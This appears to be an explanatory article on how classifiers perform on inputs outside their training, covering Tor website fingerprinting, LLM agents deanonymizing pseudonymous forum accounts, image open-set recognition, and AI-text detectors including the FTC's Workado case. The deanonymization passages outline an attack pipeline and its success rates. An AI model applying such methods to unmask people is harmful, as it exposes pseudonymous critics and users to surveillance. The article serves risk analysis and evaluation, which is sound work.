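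The table shows results for one of the two classifiers on four anonymity networks. The scores are macro-F1, which combines the share of each service's traffic that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that service that are right, then averages over services. "Forced choice" means the classifier had to assign traffic to a service it was trained on. "With rejection" means it could label traffic "unknown" when its confidence was low.

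| Network | Closed-world | Forced choice | With rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 78.5% | 56.4% | 64.9% |
| I2P | 88.8% | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| FreeNet | 95.9% | 63.6% | 66.3% |
| ZeroNet | 89.8% | 66.4% | 69.6% |

The classifier had its highest closed-world score on FreeNet but still handled unseen services there poorly. When video was the withheld service, the classifier labeled 88% of it as web browsing. Its average confidence was about 98% for both unseen and known services, so no threshold could separate them well. On Tor, average confidence was 68% for unseen services and 81% for known ones, and rejecting low-confidence inputs recovered more of the loss.

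The size of these drops depends partly on how much withheld traffic was in the test. Handling unfamiliar services is also a different problem from handling unfamiliar websites, so the numbers don't apply to website fingerprinting. But they show that a classifier can be wrong with high confidence about something new, in which case letting it abstain hardly helps.

Yuan and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They tested a classifier on 1,000 web pages, with users opening up to five pages in quick succession. Its mean average precision, which summarizes how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, was 50.5% in the closed world and 44.1% in the open world.

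Their open-world test was easier, though. They trained the classifier on examples of unmonitored pages and drew the unmonitored test pages from the same fixed collection of websites. Every open-world session also included monitored pages, so the classifier never had to recognize a session without any. A small gap between closed-world and open-world scores may therefore mean only that the unmonitored pages were easy to recognize.

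### Matching anonymous accounts to people

People also leave patterns in what they write. Someone who posts under a pseudonym may mention a job, a city and a hobby that together fit only one person. A human investigator might need hours to put these clues together. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) showed that language models can do it for thousands of accounts.

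In their first experiment, an AI agent searched the web for the identities of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed these links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, so its *precision*, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. Although the agent could search the whole web, this was in effect a closed-set test, because every target had a public identity to find.

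For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues built a system in which a language model summarizes the clues in each account, a fast search picks out the most similar candidates, and a model compares these in detail. The system gives a confidence score and abstains if the score is too low. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, it found the right account for 45% of the profiles at 99% precision. An older method adapted for comparison found 0.1%.

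Every profile in this test also had a matching account, which Lermen and colleagues acknowledge is a best-case scenario. The "99% precision" figure is easy to misread because the only possible mistake was to choose the wrong account for somebody who had one. As with police face searches, the figure would fall if many of the people had no account to find, but this test doesn't measure by how much.

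In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues did include accounts with no match. They split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later account, with a year's gap between them, and had the system match the two. They then added 5,000 earlier accounts with no later counterpart. From the error rates, they calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system would find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

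Five thousand accounts are too few to establish this claim. At that ratio, a single false match among the 5,000 would have reduced precision to about 4%, so the system must have made none. But zero errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%. At an error rate of 0.06%, precision would be about 1.5% if one account in 10,000 had a match, 56% if one in 100 did, and 85% if one in ten did. The experiment therefore supports the attack well when matches are fairly common, but leaves its precision almost unknown when they are extremely rare.

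The test closest to a real attack used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of them correct. They had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

### Longer lists

A longer list of candidates makes each match harder. At 90% precision, the system in the LinkedIn experiment found 68% of the matching accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% for a million. The decline was steeper in website fingerprinting, where accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points as the list grew from five sites to 100. A likely reason is that years of comments contain far more distinguishing detail than the traffic from one page visit.

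However, a longer list is also more likely to include the target. Suppose the target is equally likely to be any of the 89,000 forum users. A list of 1,000 includes the target about 1.1% of the time, so an attacker who uses it finds only 0.8% of targets, compared with 55% using the full list. The short list is therefore nearly useless, even though the attack is more accurate with it when the target is on the list.

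### Attackers who need only a few hits

People may still be at risk when average accuracy in the open world is poor, because an attacker can choose whom to target, ignore every uncertain result and act on the few that remain. Cherubin and colleagues expect attempts to monitor Tor users in general to fail, but write that an attacker who focuses on one website and one known browser setup may succeed.

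Choosing the target can also make the closed-world assumption more reasonable. If investigators have evidence that a suspect uses one of five forums, they can ignore most of the web. Wang similarly argues that the assumption is more reasonable for Tor's hidden services, websites that exist only within the network, because there are relatively few of them.

An attacker who searches for many people at once can tolerate a low success rate. If a government tried to identify 10,000 pseudonymous critics who all had a findable public profile, a system that found 9% of them would expose 900 people. Someone deciding whether to rely on a pseudonym should therefore care less about a system's average accuracy than about how many people it can identify while answering only when it is confident.

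This is a good argument that these attacks are dangerous, but it doesn't justify the closed-world scores. A selective attacker depends on a very low false positive rate, which a closed-world test can't measure. The best evidence for the threat from selective attackers comes from the open-world tests by Wang, Shadbeh and Lermen and their colleagues.

Wang adds that people return to the same websites. If an attack has a 20% chance of detecting each visit, independently of the others, it will detect at least one of ten visits 89% of the time. But the chances may not be independent. Cherubin and colleagues found that for six of the 100 most popular sites, the attack missed more than 90% of visits. Someone who keeps returning to such a site may stay hidden for much longer than the calculation implies, though they can't easily tell that their site is one of them.

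## Image classifiers and objects they were never taught

A standard image classifier is like the mushroom app without a "none of these" option. The last step of its calculation forces it to choose one of the classes it learned in training, whatever the photograph shows.

### Why the classifier always has an answer

For each class on the list, a neural network computes a score, called a *logit*, which can be any number. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into shares. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. With scores z₁, z₂ and z₃ for three classes, the first class gets:

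share of class 1 = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

An image classifier divides 100% among its classes and outputs the class with the largest share. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and someone submits photographs of a dog, a fox and a teapot. The scores in this example are invented.

| Photograph | Scores (cat, dog, horse) | Shares (cat, dog, horse) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
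| Dog | 7, 10, 6 | 4.7%, 93.6%, 1.7% | Dog |
| Fox | 1, 4, 0 | 4.7%, 93.6%, 1.7% | Dog |
| Teapot | 0.1, 0, 0 | 35.6%, 32.2%, 32.2% | Cat |

The fox photograph scores six points lower than the dog photograph for all three animals, so there was much less evidence for any of them. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it gives both photographs a 93.6% probability of being a dog. The teapot is classified as a cat because its cat score is a tenth of a point above its next highest score.

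At best, the 93.6% is the probability that the photograph shows a dog, *given that it shows a cat, a dog or a horse*. Like the accuracy of the mushroom app, it is conditional, and you can't use it to check whether the photograph shows one of those three animals.

Unknown objects can get high scores as well as high shares. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. The network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, its *features*. It computes a class's score by multiplying each feature by that class's weight for it and adding up the results. Many of a class's weights are close to zero, because those features only matter for telling other classes apart. A photograph of a fox may differ greatly from photographs of dogs in features that have near-zero weights for the dog class, but these differences will hardly change its dog score. For one class, the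 average score was 8.96 for 40 photographs of that class and 8.14 for the photographs of unknown objects that the network most confidently put in it.

### Familiar classes in new photographs

Accuracy can also fall when the object is on the list but the photographs come from a new source. A well-known early demonstration used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 photographs, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to the same website in about the same years and gave paid labelers the same instructions.

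The best model's accuracy fell from 83% on the old test to 72% on the new one. All the models dated from 2018 or earlier, and their accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the drop was 3 to 15 points.

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 photographs the sampling error is only about one point. Overfitting to the old test through years of tuning doesn't seem to explain it either. If it did, the newest models, which had had the most tuning, should have dropped the most, but models with higher original scores tended to drop less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

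The best defense of the old test is that the models ranked in almost the same order on the new photographs, so the old scores were usually a good guide for choosing between two models. However, 83% was too high an estimate of accuracy on the new photographs, even though every object in them was on the list.

### Ways to reject an unknown object

The simplest remedy is to have the classifier answer "unknown" when its largest share is below a confidence threshold of, say, 90%. In the example, this rejects the teapot but accepts the fox. A threshold on the largest raw score does better, because the dog scores 10 and the fox only 4. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) recommends raw scores for this reason.

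Other methods measure how far a new photograph's features are from those of the training photographs. In one version, the developer averages the features of the training photographs in each class, and the system rejects a new photograph whose features are far from every average. The *Mahalanobis distance* adjusts this measurement for how much the features normally vary in each direction. Another version uses the distance to the few most similar training photographs.

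Distance methods can fail on surprisingly simple images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested detectors on simple artificial images, such as the all-black image a broken camera might produce. One modern network with a Mahalanobis detector accepted every all-black image as a known object. Three feature-based methods, including Mahalanobis, each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

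A developer can also collect pictures of objects outside the classes a network was taught and train it to be unsure about them. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that this method worked best on the standard, mostly small benchmarks but struggled in a large-scale test. That is a reason for caution, since a camera may capture a much wider variety of things than any collection of samples contains.

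### Two measures of rejection

Researchers usually report two measures of how well a detector separates known from unknown objects. Both require the detector to give each photograph a score, which should be higher for known objects.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For the *false positive rate at 95% recall*, the tester sets a threshold that accepts 95% of the known photographs and reports the share of unknown ones that also get through. (Bhatti and colleagues did the reverse, fixing the share of unknown pictures rejected at 95%.)

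*Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports both measures for a range of detectors on photographs of African and Swedish wildlife. The table shows four of them. MaxSoftmax is the plain threshold on the largest share, and the other three also use the features.

| Detector | African: AUROC | African: false positives | Swedish: AUROC | Swedish: false positives |
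|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSoftmax | 93.1% | 19.2% | 91.2% | 28.9% |
| ViM | 93.5% | 14.4% | 94.3% | 16.2% |
| NNGuide | 92.9% | 28.7% | 97.8% | 8.8% |
| PostMax | 94.2% | 18.3% | 80.6% | 58.5% |

On the African photographs, all four detectors have an AUROC of about 93% or 94%, but NNGuide fails to flag twice as many unknown animals as ViM. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use.

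A detector can also have a high AUROC even though it can't recognize a whole group of objects as unknown. Suppose 86% of unknown photographs score below every known one, and the other 14% have the same distribution of scores as known ones. The AUROC is 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.5, or 93%. But a threshold that accepts 95% of known photographs also accepts 95% of that 14%, and no other threshold can separate that group from the known photographs.

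Neither measure reflects the inside share, π. If 100 of 1,000 photographs from an automatic camera show listed animals, MaxSoftmax with the African error rate accepts 95 of those 100 and about 173 of the other 900. Only 35% of the photographs it accepts then show a listed animal.

The classifier will also give some of those 95 the wrong name. AUROC ignores these errors, a flaw that *SmoothOperator* (2026) points out. Some researchers therefore add the *open-set classification rate* (OSCR), which credits a known object only if the classifier also names it correctly. On ImageNet, a classifier tested by Vaze and colleagues had an AUROC of 78.7% on relatively easy unknown classes but an OSCR of 67.0%.

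Rejecting unknown inputs can work well in a narrow domain. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) tested two systems that recognize individual cattle by their muzzles. In a closed-set test, they were right 99.5% and 99.9% of the time. With a threshold that accepted one unknown animal in 1,000 as known, they still identified 93.6% and 96.1% of the known ones. The testers chose that threshold using the test answers, which a farmer wouldn't have.

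### Does a better classifier reject better?

Vaze and colleagues found evidence that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes are also better at rejecting unknown ones. If so, we can learn something about a classifier's open-world performance from its closed-set score. They trained classifiers by three methods on standard image datasets, withholding some classes each time, and compared accuracy on the known classes with AUROC for rejecting the unknown ones. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

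That figure probably overstates the link. Most of the variation was between datasets, and some datasets are easier in both respects. Handwritten digits, for example, are easy to classify and easy to tell from digits left out of training.

Their larger test avoids this problem because every classifier had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose 1,000 classes closely related to the known ones and 1,000 distant ones as unknowns. The correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both.

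They also tested how improving a classifier affects its ability to reject unknown objects. On a collection with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, better training raised the AUROC of the plain confidence threshold from 57.7% to 82.7%. The best specialized method at the time had reached 79.3%. Their explanation is that a more accurate classifier tends to have better *calibration*, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, so low confidence becomes a better sign of an unknown object.

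Later work has found limits to the pattern. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of one ResNet, trained on ImageNet with different recipes, using 21 detectors and eight collections of unknowns. Rejection improved with accuracy up to a point, then got worse as more advanced training recipes pushed accuracy higher. A developer who picks the most accurate version may therefore get one that is worse at rejecting unknowns than a less accurate version.

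Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the link between a network's accuracy and its false positives depends on the detector. With a plain confidence threshold, false positives fell roughly in line with rising accuracy. When they gave each network its best detector, the link disappeared, and networks trained only on the standard ImageNet classes all did about equally well. Some of the most accurate networks in their survey were surprisingly poor at rejecting objects they were never taught.

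Vaze and colleagues asked in their title whether a good closed-set classifier is "all you need", and Rabinowitz and colleagues answer no. Their detector compares a photograph's features with the average for the predicted class, both before and after applying the class's weights, and multiplies the result by the top score. It beat plain scores and earlier detectors on ImageNet with five types of network. *Open-Set Biometrics* (Su, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also improved face and gait recognition by simulating searches for unenrolled people during training. These results are compatible with the correlation, because a good classifier can help even if it isn't enough on its own.

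Weak classifiers do seem to be bad at rejecting unknown inputs. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a model that sorts epileptic seizures by type from brain recordings had an accuracy of 55% to 74% on known types, and the better of two detectors had an AUROC of only 64% on unknown ones. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee good rejection, and even a perfect correlation between the two would only help to rank systems. The ImageNet classifier that Vaze and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 78.8% on known classes and an AUROC of 72.8% on the closely related unknown classes, and the AUROC couldn't have been calculated from the accuracy alone.

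### A plant app meets hands and mushrooms

In most of these tests, researchers created the unknowns by withholding classes from a curated collection. A 2016 contest instead tested classifiers on 8,000 photographs that came mostly or entirely from users of the Pl@ntNet phone app. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025) describes how eight research groups trained the classifiers on 113,205 photographs of 1,000 plant species from Western Europe. Of the test photographs, 4,633 showed one of these species. The other 3,367 showed something else, including houseplants, artificial plants, mushrooms, animals, food, and people's hands and legs.

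The organizers scored the systems by mean average precision, which is higher when a system ranks correct identifications above false ones. The best system's score fell moderately, from 0.827 without the unknown photographs to 0.742 with them. Goëau and colleagues thought the networks coped fairly well, perhaps because they had already learned a wide range of visual patterns from ImageNet.

The special rejection methods added almost nothing to the scores. One team trained a separate network on 70,000 plant photographs and 70,000 other pictures to filter out non-plants, and its score rose from 0.736 to 0.738. Another team set a threshold that was far too strict, and its score fell from 0.629 to 0.367.

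Unknown photographs made up 42% of the test because of how the organizers built it. Users had shared the known photographs and other people had checked them, which happened with fewer than 3% of the app's queries in 2015. Goëau and colleagues suspected that unknowns were much more common in practice, so they gradually removed known photographs from the test. When only 25% of the remaining photographs showed a listed species, no system scored above 0.45.

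The systems judged each photograph as well as before, but a lower inside share meant more false names for every correct one, as with the mushroom app. The best threshold also changed. One team had submitted the same system with two thresholds. The looser one scored higher on the official test, 0.703 to 0.669, but the stricter one did better when unknowns were very common. A developer therefore needs some idea of the inside share both to choose a threshold and to interpret the results.

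### Outsiders are a sample too

Open-set tests like these measure how well a system handles outside inputs (r), but only for the inputs included in the test. Those inputs become a second reference set, and the rejection rate holds only for objects like them.

In the wildlife results, the methods ranked differently on the African and Swedish photographs. Someone who had seen only the African photographs would have chosen PostMax for its AUROC, but it let through 58.5% of the unknown animals on the Swedish ones. NNGuide had the most false positives of the four methods on the African photographs and the fewest on the Swedish ones.

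A benchmark can also be hard for one system in particular. The makers of ImageNet-O chose pictures that had fooled a ResNet-50. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) reports that ResNet-50 did worst of the 525 models tested on it. When the researchers made the unknown classes harder, every model got worse, and at the hardest level detection was close to chance.

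Some pictures used to test classifiers on unknown objects contain known ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random pictures from each of the collections researchers commonly used as unknowns for ImageNet. An object from the 1,000 known classes appeared in 59.5% of the pictures in one collection of scenes and 57.0% in one of plant and animal species. Hayfields counted as unknown although "hay" is a known class, and pictures labeled "striped" often showed zebras, another known class. In the two collections that Vaze and colleagues built, the share was 53.4% for classes distant from the known ones and 41.6% for classes close to them.

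These mistakes made detectors look worse than they were. In one picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat that isn't on the list, a strong network recognized the oranges in the background. "Orange" is a known class, so the answer was correct, but the test counted it as a failure to reject. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so it rejected the picture and was scored as correct. In the species collection, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed false positives contained a known object. Such errors lower the scores of better classifiers more, so if anything they probably weakened the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found.

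Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner collection, NINCO, with 5,879 pictures in 64 unknown classes, and checked every picture themselves. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known photographs, the best detector also accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions. It accepted 84% of the donuts (as bagels) and 69% of the plates of spaghetti bolognese (as carbonara), but rejected many other classes well. An average over the 64 classes depends on how many such difficult classes the testers include, so the team recommends publishing the result for each class.

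Choosing the test classes more carefully doesn't remove the problem because, as they note, "there is no way to randomly sample from the set of concepts" that a classifier might meet. Testing more untaught classes does help, and we can estimate by how much. Suppose the mushroom app rejects 90% of the photographs of unlisted species in a test, and those species make up half of the unlisted mushrooms that people photograph. Nobody has tested the other half, so r, the share of all unlisted mushrooms that the app rejects, lies between 45% and 95%. If 60% of all photographs show listed species and the app still names 99% of those correctly, its overall accuracy is between 77.4% and 97.4%. Without the test, the range was 59.4% to 99.4%.

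The "half" in this calculation is a guess, as the inside share often is. It would be better to draw the outsiders from the photographs users submit, as the plant contest suggests. The result would still hold only for that app and its users, and would go out of date as they changed, but it would cover the photographs that matter most to the people running the app.

### When detection can be learned

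Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, no method can learn from known examples alone to reject every kind of unknown input. In their setup, an algorithm sees only examples of known classes and must choose a classifier from some family, such as neural networks of a given design. Detection is *learnable* if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest that any classifier in the family could achieve. This must hold for every combination of known and unknown inputs that the theory allows, however common the unknowns are.

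If the theory allows every combination, detection is not learnable for any family that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. One obstacle is overlap, where some photographs might equally well show a known or an unknown object. Whether it is better to accept them depends on how common unknown objects are, and the training examples contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable when three conditions hold. The family of classifiers must have a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexibly it can divide up inputs, as ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally do. There must be no limit on how many inputs a classifier in the family can accept as known. And for every input, some classifier in the family must be able to reject it. The difficulty is that any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the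 examples give no way to tell whether a gap will contain more known objects or something new.

They also proved that detection is learnable in some cases. If there are only finitely many possibilities for what the known data look like, and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when the family meets a *compatibility condition*. For each possibility, a single classifier must come close to the best result both on the known classes and on every kind of unknown input the theory allows. Detection can also be learnable when there are only finitely many possible inputs. Digital photographs meet that requirement, but there are so many possible photographs that the guarantee may be of little practical use. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC.

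Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They allow an algorithm to keep collecting examples until it has enough, even if nobody can say in advance how many it will need. With this weaker requirement, several of the negative results become positive, as the table shows.

| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Learnable with enough examples? | Can we fix the number in advance? |
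|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than a set distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and either the known or the unknown inputs are smoothly distributed | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the known inputs fill a region without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
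| The same, and the known inputs also have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

"No" in this table means that no algorithm works in every case that fits the assumption. A detector may still work well in a particular application. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data have some of these helpful properties.

A detector that assumes a gap accepts any input within the set distance of a training example and rejects everything else, much like the distance methods developers already use. It never accepts an outsider if the gap is real, but a developer can't check whether the gap is real using known examples alone. The fur seals that passed for sea lions probably fall inside any gap the detector could use. The photographs do contain enough information to tell the two animals apart, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a network trained on a much longer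 list, which includes fur seals, recognized 92% of the fur seals.

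## AI-text detectors: a 98% accuracy claim and the regulator's case

An AI-text detector judges whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. A test of its accuracy covers only certain kinds of text, by certain people and certain AI models, and customers may submit others. A missing class is seldom the problem, as it was with the fox and the teapot, because nearly every text belongs to one of the detector's classes. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, acted against a company over the gap between the text used in testing and the text customers may submit.

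Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Others use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text.

### The Workado case

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold its AI Content Detector to marketers, students and other writers for $49 a month. The company advertised on its website that the tool could predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text, and named ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also claimed that the detector's training material included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

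According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and Workado had not tested it on the kind of text its customers submit.

In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (2023), the students, Sivesind and Winje, reported 98.2% accuracy for the model and labeled the result "in-domain", meaning that the test used the same kind of abstracts as the training. Workado's 98.3% claim, which the FTC traces to these results despite the 0.1-point difference, left out that condition.

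The students had also published results for non-academic text. The table combines their figures with those in the complaint. The bottom row is a calculation that assumes each test had equal numbers of human and AI texts and that both non-academic figures come from the same test.

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% at best |
| AI-written texts caught | 99.7% | 53.2% |
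| Human-written texts wrongly flagged | about 3% | about 4% |

If those assumptions hold, the model was hardly more likely to label human writing as AI-generated when the text was unfamiliar. Its accuracy fell because it missed almost half of the AI writing.

In the FTC's complaint, 53% is the share of *AI-written* non-academic texts that the model detected. In its press release, the FTC dropped that condition and called the figure the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, did the same. The FTC's head of consumer protection added that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. The comparison is fairer for marketers who submitted only AI text to see whether it would pass as human, because for them the detection rate is the accuracy. The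 complaint makes the comparison with these users in mind.

Workado promised results for three AI systems that the students had not used to generate their training data, and it warned on its website that professors might mark down AI-written essays. These statements weaken two arguments Workado could have made, that 98% was a real test result and that many customers only wanted to make their writing sound less robotic. The second argument has some support, because Workado also advertised that the tool would flag human writing that "sounds robotic".

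These claims remain allegations. Workado settled without admitting or denying them, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*, and admitted only the facts needed to establish jurisdiction. The FTC proposed the order in April 2025 and finalized it on August 21. The order imposes no fine for past conduct, but each future violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. The company must also email its subscribers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. The order lasts at least 20 years.

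### AI models released after training

Developers can only train a detector on text from AI models that already exist. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built two detectors that use 30 measurable features of a text, such as the variety of its vocabulary. They trained one on a collection of essays, news and fiction, and the other on a larger, more varied collection. They tested both on text from three AI models released after the collections were compiled.

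| AI text from | Missed by first detector | Missed by second detector |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's own collection | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

Each detector did well on two of the new models and badly on one, but the model it did badly on was not the same one for every detector. So a good result on one new model is weak evidence that a detector will do well on the next. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) reports a similar spread for a different kind of detector, which was right 92% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 69% on GPT-5.

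The second detector's low miss rates are also weak evidence of accuracy, because a detector that flags nearly everything will miss little. On its own collection, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%. The test on new models contained only AI text, so it couldn't measure how often the detector wrongly flagged human text.

Old detectors can become useless when tested on newer models. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested an open-source detector trained on GPT-2 output with text from four much newer models. On news articles its AUROC was between 40% and 47%, which means that it gave a human article a higher AI score than an AI-written one more often than not.

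### New kinds of text

A detector's accuracy can fall more when the kind of text changes than when the AI model does. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers in one collection of questions and answers. Five other AI models wrote the test answers, both for that collection and for a second one. Within the first collection, RoBERTa had an AUROC of at least 97.6% on every new model's answers. On the second, DeBERTa fell to between 49.9% and 60.7%, close to guessing, whichever model had written the answers, while ELECTRA stayed above 90%. The five AI models were small, so the pattern may differ for the most capable ones.

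The errors that Pudasaini and colleagues examined suggest one reason. Their second detector relied most on the number of paragraphs. The human texts it classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it wrongly flagged had a median of one, the same as the AI texts it caught. The detector had partly learned how the collection was formatted, which doesn't help it classify a one-paragraph product review.

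### Writers whose first language isn't English

The best-known complaint about detectors comes from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of these essays as AI-generated, while the seven rarely flagged texts by native speakers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that its own tool showed a significant gap only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

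Those detectors are now old, and comparing two groups of writers also mixes up the effects of language with those of topic and genre. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided the second problem by using 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each paired with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on them. On the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as free of AI writing, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for Log-rank.

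Professional editing cut MAGE's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. If detectors simply mistook non-native English for AI text, editing should have lowered every rate that had room to fall, so the choice of detector seems to matter far more than the editing does. The study can't show whether any of the 13 detectors is biased against non-native writers, because it included no manuscripts that native speakers wrote from scratch. It also left out the leading commercial tools, including Pangram. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) notes that the version of Pangram released in May 2026 wrongly flags non-native writers less often than before.

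*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a later version of Pangram caught 71% of AI text in languages other than English, while an open model caught 36% of the same texts.

### Text that someone has edited

Many people ask an AI to polish drafts they wrote themselves. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested how detectors classify such drafts. Originality.ai, a commercial detector, correctly classified 96% of unpolished Arabic articles and wrongly flagged 8% of the human-written ones as AI-written. It flagged 88% of human-written articles after light polishing by the AI models Mistral or Gemma-3, but light polishing by Claude Sonnet 4 made little difference.

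Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the user wants to know. A school may allow AI help with grammar but not essays that an AI wrote from scratch. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on 36,427 documents. Its benchmarks counted any human text that an AI had edited as AI prose, even in one benchmark's lightest edits, where the AI had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Because these definitions conflict, the paper leaves edited texts out of Pangram's score, so the 98% accuracy covers only texts whose wording came entirely from a person or entirely from an AI.

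### The case for newer detectors

Within those limits, the best commercial tools are now very good. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, found that Pangram's detector caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people. Given a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.03%. Even at that rate, if one text in ten were AI-written, 99.7% of Pangram's flags would be right. Similarly, in the study of web content, Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before AI text was common.

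The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, as available in June 2026, on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human texts were 495 passages written before 2022 by bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The models wrote some of the AI texts in response to a simple request and others by imitating an author's style, given five of that author's passages.

| Detector | Human text flagged | Simple AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
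|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Most of Originality.ai's false positives were fiction. It wrongly flagged 10% of the human-written fiction but only 1% of the human-written blog posts and scientific writing. The human authors were all well known, so the low false positive rates may not hold for students' writing.

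Jabarian and Imas also tested the detectors by genre, using 1,992 human-written passages, including news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews. They propose that an institution decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to stay under that cap. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept its ability to detect AI text. Pangram also held up against a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection. The humanizer evaded GPTZero and Originality.ai more easily.

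Newer tools also avoid some judgments they can't make reliably. Most makers recommend a minimum length, and Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" instead of choosing between human and AI. This abstention protects writers only if users respect it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked both tools on essays from before ChatGPT's release. The "AI" label was very rarely wrong, but false positives became much more common when the researchers counted "mixed" as a sign of AI use. A university that treats "mixed" as grounds for an accusation therefore can't rely on the error rate of the "AI" label.

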